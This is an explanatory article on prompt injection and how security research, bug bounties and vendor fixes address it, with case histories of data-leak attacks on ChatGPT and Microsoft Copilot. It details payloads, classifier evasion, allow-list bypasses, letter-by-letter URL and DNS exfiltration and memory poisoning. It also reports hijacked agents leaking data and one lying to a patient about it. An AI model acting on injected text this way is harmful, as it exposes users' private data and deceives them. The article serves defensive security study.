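# Security research, bug bounties and vendor patching as a check on prompt injection attacks

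## How a prompt injection flaw is found, reported and fixed

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The name dates from 2022, when developers were starting to build products on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the system reads for its user, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. Security researchers, rather than criminals, have found most of the known exploits against AI assistants. They reported them to the vendors that make the products, who mostly changed the products before any known criminal use. How much protection this gives depends on what each change stops an attacker from doing, and therefore on how the attack works.

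Suppose Maria uses an AI assistant that can read her mailbox. A stranger emails her about a delivery and hides two sentences below the visible message, in white text on a white background. Maria can't see them, but the assistant receives them with the rest of the text. The hidden sentences are instructions to find the office door code in Maria's older mail and end the answer with a picture whose web address contains that code. Later, Maria asks for a summary of her new messages, and the assistant includes the picture. To display it, her browser has to request it from that address, which is on the stranger's server, so the door code ends up in the server's log without Maria clicking anything.

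The hidden sentences are the payload, the specific wording or file that carries the injected instruction. Maria's inbox is the entry path, which is how the attacker's text reaches the model. The image request is the exit channel, which is how the data leaves. Microsoft (2025) describes the same sequence in an account of its own defences and lists other exit channels: a link the user has to click, a tool that can write to a public page, and a tool that leaks one bit at a time because an outsider can see whether it was used.

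The attack needs private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out, all in one system. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and counts about a dozen products that leaked data through web addresses of this kind. The danger is smaller when one part is missing. Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a Microsoft page for testing models. The page could leak data through images but had no feature for bringing in outside content, so the post rates the flaw as only medium in severity.

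### Why the weakness persists

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. That sequence contains the vendor's instructions, Maria's request and the stranger's email. Vendors put markers between the parts to show which came from the user and which from a tool such as the mailbox reader, and they train the model to give the parts different authority. But the markers are also tokens, and any effect they have comes from that training.

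Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the markers that label each part of a model's input had little effect on which role the model perceived, while the style of the text had a large one. The researchers trained a classifier on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages inside different markers, so that the classifier could learn only the trace a marker leaves. They then tested it on a conversation about gardening. Passages phrased like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85 per cent probability under the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make AI agents (systems that can act, for instance by running commands) leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured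 the least role confusion to 70 per cent where it measured the most.

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw of older websites. A site that looks up customers by name may build its database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language of databases, can then rewrite the command. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot for the name. The database sets the command's structure regardless of what fills the slot, so it treats any input there as a name, even if it looks like a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference between the two flaws to SQL having a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, which natural language lacks.

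In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning about comparing the two flaws. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a cure. He explains that a model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories for instructions and data, so there is "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way that SQL injection was. He recommends designing systems on the assumption that an attacker can confuse the model, and limiting what a confused model can do. He also recalls that SQL injection, which had a clean cure, was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins.

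Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside models of the present design. One step runs as follows. Take the list of numbers by which the model represents a token, and try to tell from it whether the token came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

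½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same spread of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even the best possible judge errs 5 per cent of the time. For the first layer of a model the overlap is plain, since the word "write" gets the same numbers wherever it comes from. For the deeper layers, where the surrounding text has already altered the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee under stated conditions. It does not stop vendors from making successful attacks very rare.

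### From discovery to publication

All flaws that share one underlying cause form a vulnerability class. Here the cause is the model's inability to separate instructions from data reliably. Researchers, however, report single flaws, and a report passes through a fairly settled series of stages. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists them as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. (CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between researchers and vendors.)

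A researcher usually finds a flaw by setting up accounts, planting a payload and getting the product to leak the researcher's own test data. The researcher then tells the vendor privately and delays publication until a fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. This requires a way to report the flaw to the vendor. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for such reports. Among the 48 vendors whose policies mention AI flaws, about two thirds commit to a timetable for responding.

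The vendor's staff first try to reproduce the attack, a step known as triage. This is difficult with prompt injection because a model's output is partly random, so a payload that worked for the researcher may fail for the vendor. Five vendors in the same survey cited poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI reports. Staff then rate the attack's severity based on its consequences. Microsoft does not count an injection as a vulnerability if it only changes the wording of an answer, but does if it leaks data or triggers an action the user did not intend. Developers then write and test a fix, and the researcher often tries the attack again to confirm that it fails.

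If the report qualifies, the vendor pays a reward called a bug bounty, though vendors differ on which AI flaws are eligible. The vendor may also assign a CVE, a public identifier that security tools use to find affected systems. Assigning CVEs to flaws in cloud products, which run on the vendor's own machines, is a recent practice. A 2019 rule allowed CVEs for cloud flaws that customers or others had to act on, and Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) shows the company using them this way. Cloud providers generally did not disclose flaws when customers had nothing to install. With *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft began issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act, citing new CVE rules that recommend, but do not require, an identifier for any flaw with the potential for significant harm. Cloud flaws below the critical grade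 can still be fixed without a CVE, so a count of CVEs will understate how many prompt injection flaws vendors have fixed.

Publication is the researcher's last step, but users still have to install the fix. CERT/CC calls this stage deployment and lists it after public awareness.

### How long a flaw stays open

Three important measures of time are easy to confuse. A hypothetical flaw in a coding assistant that programmers install on their own computers can illustrate them.

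| Date | Event | Days since the flaw appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The vendor releases a version with the flaw | 0 |
| 12 April | A researcher reports it | 42 |
| 12 May | The vendor releases a fix | 72 |
| 20 May | The researcher and the vendor publish | 80 |
| 30 June | The last user installs the fix | 121 |

The report-to-fix time, from the report to the vendor's fix, is 30 days. The patch gap, from the release of the fix to its installation, is 49 days for the slowest user and zero for someone who updated at once. The exposure window is the period when someone can use the flaw against a victim, from the flaw's introduction until the last affected copy is fixed. Here it lasts 121 days. Halving the report-to-fix time would shorten the window by 15 days, but it would not shorten the first 42 days, when nobody was working on the flaw and a criminal might have found it.

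If the same assistant had run on the vendor's machines, the window would have closed for every user on 12 May, after 72 days. In a server-side fix like this, the vendor changes its own computers and customers install nothing. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a data leak in its Copilot assistant, this way, and *EchoLeak* (2025) sets out the timeline from January of that year. Installed software is repaired one laptop at a time, and some owners switch off automatic updates. From 20 May criminals can read how the attack works, while the slowest user remains open to it for another 41 days. A CVE helps here because a company can use it to search its computers for the old version. The drawback of server-side fixes is that outsiders cannot inspect the change and have to repeat the attack to find out whether it still works.

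### What a fix can remove

A fix for Maria's assistant could remove any of five things, and each leaves the stranger with a different amount of work.

The easiest fix targets the payload. The vendor trains a filter to recognise the hidden sentences, or trains the model to refuse them, and the attacker has to reword them. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since there are infinitely many ways to say the same thing. Microsoft's own filter, Prompt Shields, is trained on known techniques and needs continual updating. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that models trained to refuse injections largely memorise known attacks. Such a fix still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to test new wordings, and failed tests can show up in the vendor's logs.

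Closing the entry path means the assistant no longer reads certain material, such as mail from unknown senders. Rewording the attack then doesn't help, and the stranger needs another route to the model, perhaps a shared document or a web page that Maria is likely to ask about. Vendors have a reason to hesitate, because reading outside material is much of what people want an assistant for.

A vendor can block the exit channel without fixing the injection itself. The assistant may still obey the hidden sentences, but the browser no longer loads images from unknown servers, so the door code doesn't leak through them. Microsoft did this after Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind Embrace the Red, reported an image leak, and it then blocked certain untrusted links as well. Microsoft calls such measures deterministic because they stop a given technique every time, whereas a filter only makes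 the technique less likely to succeed. The attacker must then find a channel the vendor has overlooked or attempt something that doesn't require sending data out, such as deleting files.

A vendor can also take away the agent's permission to act. Copilot in Outlook, for example, drafts an email, but the user has to press send. David C endorses a stricter rule, which limits the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. With such limits in place, the attacker must trick the user into approving the action or build the attack from actions that need no approval. The second approach is realistic. In an interview for *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, described attacks that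 lists of pre-approved commands made easier, because the lists already included the commands the agent needed.

Removing this class of flaw altogether would force attackers to look for an ordinary software flaw instead. No vendor has done this, though there are attempts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several designs that would let a model read a text for information without letting the text change its goals. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tested one in which system instructions, user input and the model's answers run in separate streams. Attacks succeeded less often on nearly every benchmark, but the design does not provide the hard boundary that a parameterised query does.

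Better training and added safeguards have greatly reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with two extra layers of defence, and the success rate without them was 3.7 per cent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes. But if the 2 per cent rate holds outside the laboratory, an attacker who can email a million mailboxes would still succeed many times.

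### Two readings of the cycle

On one reading, when a researcher finds a flaw first and the vendor fixes it, criminals have less time to use it, or none, and each fix makes them do more work. This is true only if criminals were likely to find the same flaws themselves (security specialists call this rediscovery) and the fixes remove something that is hard to replace.

A competing view is that researchers and vendors fix exploits one by one but never run out of new ones to fix. The underlying flaw remains, so a fix that blocks one payload or exit channel leaves room for a variant, a new exploit that reuses the old idea and gets around the fix. This view gained some support in July 2026, when four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw. They are good evidence that skilled people can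 still find new exploits quickly, but weaker evidence about criminals, who may lack the skill or have easier ways to steal.

Both readings can be true, each of different flaws, but they imply different patterns in the record. If the cycle of reporting and patching leaves criminals less time to exploit flaws, variants should become rarer and harder to find as a product matures, and criminal use should trail well behind publication. If the supply of flaws does not run out, people should keep finding variants without much effort, even in products that vendors have already repaired. The lack of known criminal use, which vendors might cite, is consistent with both readings. It is also what we would expect if criminals had not needed prompt injection yet.

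## ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026: repeated fixes to data leaks through web addresses

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT could leak data through the address of a picture, just as Maria's assistant does. Roman Samoilenko noticed this at the end of March and Johann Rehberger found it independently in early April, as Rehberger recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*. In Samoilenko's attack, a web page added instructions to whatever a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted them into ChatGPT with the rest. Rehberger used plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT read web pages and video transcripts. Willison (2023) described Samoilenko's method on his weblog on 14 April, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, so criminals could read about the leak from then on. OpenAI began to block it in December.

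### One report, two responses

Bing Chat had the same flaw, so Rehberger reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April. His Bing demonstration used a comment or advertisement on a web page to steal other text from that page, and a single picture address carried a summary of about 200 characters. Microsoft responded with a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser to name the servers from which it may load pictures. Rehberger found four servers on the list, all Bing's own, and his old payloads stopped working. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat* says Microsoft told him of the fix on 15 June, so the fix took at most 68 days from his report. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written nearly three years later, dates the policy to May.

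OpenAI triaged the same report as "won't fix". In September Rehberger sent the company a draft describing further techniques and got only an automated reply, according to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. OpenAI held that the behaviour was a feature, SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports. Meanwhile the company kept adding ways for outside text to reach the model, including web browsing and GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build. In December, a little over eight months after the report, it introduced a check named url_safe.

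Rehberger found a way around the check on its first day, as he describes in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before showing a picture, the ChatGPT web page sends the picture's address to an OpenAI server and loads the picture only if the server rates the address safe. The server rated Rehberger's usual test address, with an email address attached to the end, unsafe. He then prepared a separate picture for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and nine of the 36 passed. He couldn't work out why the picture for "a" passed and the one for "d" failed. With this method he leaked the word "hi" in two requests. The iPhone app did not run the check.

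Microsoft's fix blocked nearly all outside pictures in Bing Chat, using a rule that the browser enforces every time and that anyone can read. OpenAI kept outside pictures, so its server had to check each address, using criteria that outsiders could only probe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from external domains. Rehberger acknowledged that the design had the advantage of letting OpenAI monitor the addresses being checked and notice an attack. Anthropic made users of its assistant Claude click before a picture loaded, a fix that took 14 days according to Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. OpenAI's response was the slowest of the three and left the most opportunity for data leaks.

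### Trusted sites that an attacker can use

A list of trusted sites fails if an attacker can collect data at one of them. By October 2024 Rehberger had found two such domains, one belonging to Microsoft's cloud storage and one to Apache, a software foundation. Anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and log each request to it, including any data added to the end of the address. An attacker could therefore host an image there, which url_safe would allow, and read the stolen data in the log.

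Rehberger reported these bypasses that October. Some still worked the following summer, when he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace the Red as the first in a month-long series on AI products. By then, ChatGPT was adding a user's recent conversations to the text the model receives at the start of each chat, so a payload in a PDF could leak those as well.

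Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, used the same storage route in August 2025. Its *AgentFlayer* describes a document whose tiny white text makes ChatGPT search the victim's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use. The researchers first tried to send the keys to an ordinary test server, but url_safe blocked the request. They then switched to an address in Microsoft's storage, and the keys arrived. The researchers had read Rehberger's earlier work on data leaks through pictures, so their find is weaker evidence of rediscovery than the two from spring 2023.

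The security company Tenable found another trusted site, Microsoft's search engine Bing. Every page in Bing's results has a Bing address that forwards the visitor to the page itself, and url_safe always approved Bing addresses, so an attacker only had to get a page into the search results. Tenable reported the flaw on 10 December 2024 and asked for an update six times. The flaw was still open when Tenable published its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (TRA-2025-06).

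Attackers cannot add data to one of these Bing addresses, because any change breaks the link. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes a way around this. The attacker gets one page for each letter indexed by Bing, then has ChatGPT load the pages in the order that spells out the data. Rehberger had done the same in December 2023 with the few letters that got through.

The Bing bypass was one of seven findings, which Tenable combined into complete attacks. Three were entry paths:

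- a comment under a blog post that the user asks ChatGPT to summarise;
- a website on an obscure topic that shows its payload only to OpenAI's page reader, and that ChatGPT finds when the user asks a question;
- a link that opens ChatGPT and submits the attacker's prompt.

The other three findings helped an attacker get past a safeguard. OpenAI uses a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and it cannot see the user's memories or conversation. Tenable got SearchGPT to end its answer with further instructions, which ChatGPT then read in its own conversation and followed. A display bug hid these instructions from the user. Tenable could also get ChatGPT to save the instructions to its memory, so the leak continued in every later chat.

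OpenAI fixed some of the seven with Tenable's help. Several still worked on ChatGPT 5, which came out in August 2025. One was the blog comment attack, which needs the Bing bypass to get data out, so the bypass was still open about eight months after Tenable reported it.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The url_safe check covered what ChatGPT displayed in the user's browser. Deep Research, a mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report, opens pages from OpenAI's servers. The security company Radware found no comparable restriction there. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the victim has connected a Gmail account and asks for research on the day's messages. The agent reads an email from the attacker, takes an employee's name and home address from another message and opens a web address that contains them. The victim sees nothing unusual on screen, and the victim's employer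 can't see the request on its network because it comes from OpenAI's servers.

Building the attack took several attempts. The agent refused both a plain instruction and one disguised as the user's request. The researchers then identified the tool it used to open pages and studied its displayed reasoning to see where it hesitated. Telling it to retry after failures helped. The attack became reliable once the email told the agent to encode the personal data first, supposedly to protect it, so that the web address contained only a meaningless-looking string. Radware reports a 100 per cent success rate. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the same email and reports a 50 per cent success rate in testing. Either rate is high enough to be useful to a criminal who can email many people. The difference may be due to Radware's use of several versions of the email.

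Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. Its own timeline shows that OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about seven weeks later, without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Published accounts differ on the date of the fix because the press release, Radware (2025), gives the September date, when OpenAI notified the company.

To fix this, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer add data to them. But an attacker could still leak data by having ChatGPT choose between ready-made addresses. On 26 September Radware reported *ZombieAgent*, in which the attacker's email supplies an address for every letter and digit and for the space. The agent spells out the secret by opening these addresses one after another. To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a numbered set of addresses for each position, so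 ten positions require 360 addresses for letters and digits alone. Rehberger had published the same letter-by-letter leak about 20 months before OpenAI made the change that it defeated.

ZombieAgent also got around a restriction on memory. ChatGPT could not use its memory after using a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but it could still use memory first and the service afterward. A file that the victim shared with ChatGPT could therefore plant a standing instruction in memory to open the attacker's email and follow it before answering any question. In another version, the agent sent the email addresses in the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which mailed the payload to each of them.

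Bugcrowd, the company that receives reports for OpenAI's bounty programme, reproduced the attack in four days and passed the report to OpenAI. It contacted OpenAI again in late October, after Radware asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* records that Radware published its description of the attack on 8 January 2026, after users had the fix.

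### The address rule of January 2026

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI set out a stricter check, in a technical paper and in a post for general readers, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The post gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Trusted sites may forward visitors elsewhere, as Bing does, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The new rule therefore applies to the exact address and works as follows:

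1. A crawler, a program that reads public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address on its own, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT fetches it without asking.
4. If it is missing, the software either tells ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user then decides.

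In Maria's case, the picture's address contains her door code. The crawler has never seen that address on a public page, so her assistant would not load the picture automatically. Rewording the payload does not help the stranger, because the check does not depend on how the model interprets it. Rehberger adds that, as far as he understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address the user types as safe for that chat. In 2023, he had guessed that url_safe might consult a search index.

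The attacker can still choose among addresses already in the index. A blog with 36 indexed pages has enough for one per letter and digit, and Embrace the Red points out that a larger site could supply a vocabulary of thousands. With N addresses, each request carries at most log₂ N bits, which is 5.2 bits for 36 addresses and 10.0 for 1,000.

| What the attacker wants | Requests with 36 addresses | Requests with 1,000 addresses |
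|---|---|---|
| A six-digit login code | 4 | 2 |
| A password of eight random lower-case letters and digits | 8 | 5 |
| 200 random characters of the same kind | 200 | 104 |

In 2023 a single request could leak a 200-character summary. The figures in the table are the attacker's best case, since they assume that every request arrives in order and that the model applies the code without error. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested split leaks on an agent in a local laboratory. Splitting the data got it past checks that look at one request at a time, but reduced the leak rate by 73 per cent. Rehberger suggests making split leaks harder still by keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or by forbidding the agent to open the same address twice in a session. The rule makes stealing a long document slow and conspicuous, but an attacker could still steal a login code.

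The security of such rules also depends on their exceptions. Anthropic lets Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. Willison had admired this design, but his *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a loophole in the exceptions that let the tool open other addresses.

Rehberger also warns, from his own experience of security work, that some of OpenAI's programmers may not know about the rule or apply it. The security company PromptArmor had just found a part of OpenAI's service that lacked the check. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a bank's customer-checking tool, built on OpenAI's models, that correctly blocks an answer containing a malicious picture and flags the conversation for review. When a developer opens the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the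 viewer loads the picture and the customer's passport number goes to the attacker. This was the same leak as in April 2023. PromptArmor reported it on 17 November 2025 and answered several rounds of questions, but Bugcrowd closed the report as "not applicable" on 4 December without OpenAI ever having seen it. OpenAI reopened the report on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor had published.

### Exits that need no web page

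ChatGPT can run Python programs in a container, a sealed-off environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point report that these programs could still look up domain names through DNS, the system that converts names into numeric addresses. When a program looks up an unfamiliar name, other servers forward the request to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive stolen data placed in the front part of the name. The replies can carry commands back to the container, and Check Point used them to take remote control of it.

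The payload could reach ChatGPT in a prompt that a website advertised as a way to unlock paid features, or in the instructions of a GPT. Check Point built a GPT that posed as a personal doctor, read a patient's laboratory results, and sent the patient's name and its own medical assessment to an outside server. When asked, the GPT told the patient that it had not sent the data anywhere. The model operated on the assumption that the container could not send data out, so it did not recognize the transfer or warn the patient.

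OpenAI's address rule did not prevent this leak because the container never fetched a web page. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious use, though victims would probably not have noticed any.

A week before that fix, OpenAI had introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that closes many exit channels at once. With it on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT also does not show pictures from the web, and Deep Research and agent mode are off. Like Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI chose a firm rule that gives up useful features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as unnecessary for most users. Personal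 accounts began to receive it in June. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not restrict network access in the coding assistant Codex, and data may still leave through apps that a company's administrators have enabled.

In July 2026, Zenity disclosed AgentForger, an attack on ChatGPT that could send data out through connected apps. An employee who clicked a crafted ChatGPT link unknowingly created and authorised a new AI agent. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* explains that the agent inherited the email, storage and chat services that the employee had already connected. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the agent checked for new instructions from the attacker every five minutes. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. The attack began with a link similar to the one Tenable had described eight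 months earlier, but this link led to the tool for building agents.

### A better fix for one exit channel

Three years of reports led to a better fix for leaks through web addresses. The first url_safe check let an attacker send whole sentences to any approved site that kept a readable log. Under the later address rule, an attacker needs a stock of indexed pages and gets only a character or two from each request. OpenAI evidently drew on the researchers' work, since its March 2026 post cites Rehberger and reproduces Radware's email. By then OpenAI had extended the check, now called Safe Url, to Deep Research and its Atlas browser.

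Some evidence from outside the company also suggests that ChatGPT's defences now work better than the model alone. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) tested ways of rewording an injection so that a model gives up a secret. It reports leaks in up to 100 per cent of trials when the researchers used an OpenAI model directly, but in none of 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product. The researchers could not tell which safeguard made the difference. With only 48 trials, the result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

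The improvement came late, however. OpenAI took more than eight months over the first report, and it still took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. More seriously, a method that Rehberger had already published could bypass the ShadowLeak fix, so OpenAI could have tested the fix against it before release. By contrast, the DNS leak and AgentForger used routes that a rule about web addresses was never meant to cover. ChatGPT gained those routes as OpenAI let it do more, and each one needs its own safeguard.

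## Microsoft Copilot, 2025 to 2026: five disclosures of similar data leaks

In 2023 Microsoft fixed Bing Chat's image leak by letting the browser load images only from a short list of servers. Microsoft 365 Copilot relies on a similar list. Between January 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported five more sets of flaws that leaked data from Copilot products. In three of the five, the stolen data passed through a Microsoft service that the defences allowed.

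Microsoft uses the name Copilot for different products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is for organisations, works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and can search any mail, chats and files that the employee using it is allowed to open. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak*. Copilot Personal is for private users, who can connect it to their own services. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, while Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal. An attack that works on one product after Microsoft has repaired the other does not mean the repair failed.

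### Microsoft's layers of defence

In its 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to limit the damage they can do. It describes several layers:

- Markers around outside text help the model to distinguish it from the user's request.
- A classifier looks for injections in that text. Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection is XPIA, short for cross-prompt injection attack, and Copilot's filter is known as the XPIA classifier.
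- Fixed rules block known exit channels. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, and the browser refuses to load pictures from servers that are not on the permitted list.
- Permissions limit the data that Copilot can reach, and some actions need the user's approval.

The fixed rules are Microsoft's deterministic blocks, but they stop only the formats and addresses that its programmers wrote them for.

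Adding layers helps less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. If two layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred, but that calculation applies to an attacker who sends emails without testing them first. An attacker with their own Copilot account can work on one layer at a time until one email gets past all of them, then send that email to everyone.

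### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported an attack called EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker only needs to email an employee who later asks Copilot a question. Before it answers, Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The attacker's email can therefore appear alongside confidential documents in that input, even if the employee never opened it.

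The attack first had to get past the classifier, which would have flagged an email that openly addressed Copilot and told it to ignore its instructions. Aim Labs wrote the email as an ordinary request to the employee, and the classifier let it through. The email also asked, supposedly for compliance reasons, that nobody refer to it. Copilot left the email out of its answer, so the employee could not tell from the answer where the instructions had come from.

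Copilot could not send email by itself, so the payload instructed it to put the data into a web address in its answer. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The link filter should have helped, but it removed only inline links, in which the address directly follows the clickable words. It missed reference-style links, in which a short label follows the words and the address appears further down next to the same label. At this stage, the attack still required the employee to click the link.

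Markdown images can also use the reference style, and a browser loads images without a click. But the attacker's server was not on the permitted list, so the browser blocked the request.

Aim Labs got around the list with Teams, Microsoft's chat service. The list permitted Teams, which had a preview function that fetched any web address included in a request. The researchers made the picture's address point to that function and contain both the attacker's address and the stolen data. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server. The employee saw at most a broken picture.

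Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability. The 2023 leaks from ChatGPT and Bing Chat also needed no click on a link, but the victim had to bring the payload in, for instance by having the assistant read a particular page. With EchoLeak, the attacker could choose a victim and send them the payload.

Microsoft made initial repairs by April 2025 and completed a server-side fix in May, about four months after the report. It published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs published its research, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to *EchoLeak*, Microsoft also began stripping reference-style links and pictures from incoming outside text, which blocks one format. It reportedly gave organisations options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. That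 blocks the entry path, but Copilot then can't use a customer's email to answer a question about that customer.

### Links that enter the user's prompt

The next three disclosures came from Varonis, a data security company, and all involved attacks that started with a link. A Copilot web address can include a parameter named q that holds a prompt, which Copilot runs as soon as someone opens the address. In its account of Reprompt, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, Varonis notes that many AI platforms have this feature and that other researchers had already described the risk in ChatGPT and Perplexity. The feature also has ordinary uses, such as sharing a question with a colleague. Microsoft describes links containing prompts as a practical one-click attack because most major assistants accept them.

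This kind of link avoids the first two layers. The markers and the XPIA classifier deal with outside text that Copilot reads on the user's behalf, but the prompt in the link arrives as though the user had typed it. Copilot is supposed to follow the user's prompts, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise the payload.

The Reprompt attack began when a user of Copilot Personal clicked such a link. The prompt made Copilot contact the attacker's server, which sent further instructions. Copilot leaked a little data with each answer, which the attacker could use to decide what to ask for next. Inspecting the link would therefore not have revealed everything the attacker was after. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

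Varonis had reported CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot Personal, in December, before that fix came out. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers* describes two techniques. In one, a link again started a query in the victim's signed-in session, and Copilot retrieved information from connected services and contacted an outside server. In the other, a malicious web page got Copilot to save the attacker's instructions in its memory, where they could affect later conversations. Researchers had found the same problem with ChatGPT's memory.

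The CoSnitch findings and Microsoft's fix became public on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the flaw was reported. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the fix was server-side, but that ending a user's sessions did not necessarily delete instructions already in Copilot's memory. An attacker's instructions could therefore keep affecting a user after the fix unless Microsoft or the user also deleted them.

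SearchLeak brought the link to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, lists sign-in codes, emails, meeting details and private company files among the data at risk. The attack combined three weaknesses, which *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool* sets out in order:

1. An employee clicks a link, and the prompt in it tells Copilot's search page to look through the employee's mailbox.
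2. Copilot writes an answer that contains a picture, with the stolen information in the picture's address.
3. The answer reaches the browser piece by piece. The browser requests the picture while the rest is still arriving, before Copilot's clean-up step can make it harmless.
4. The request goes to Bing, which is on the permitted list. Bing fetches the attacker's address and so delivers the data.

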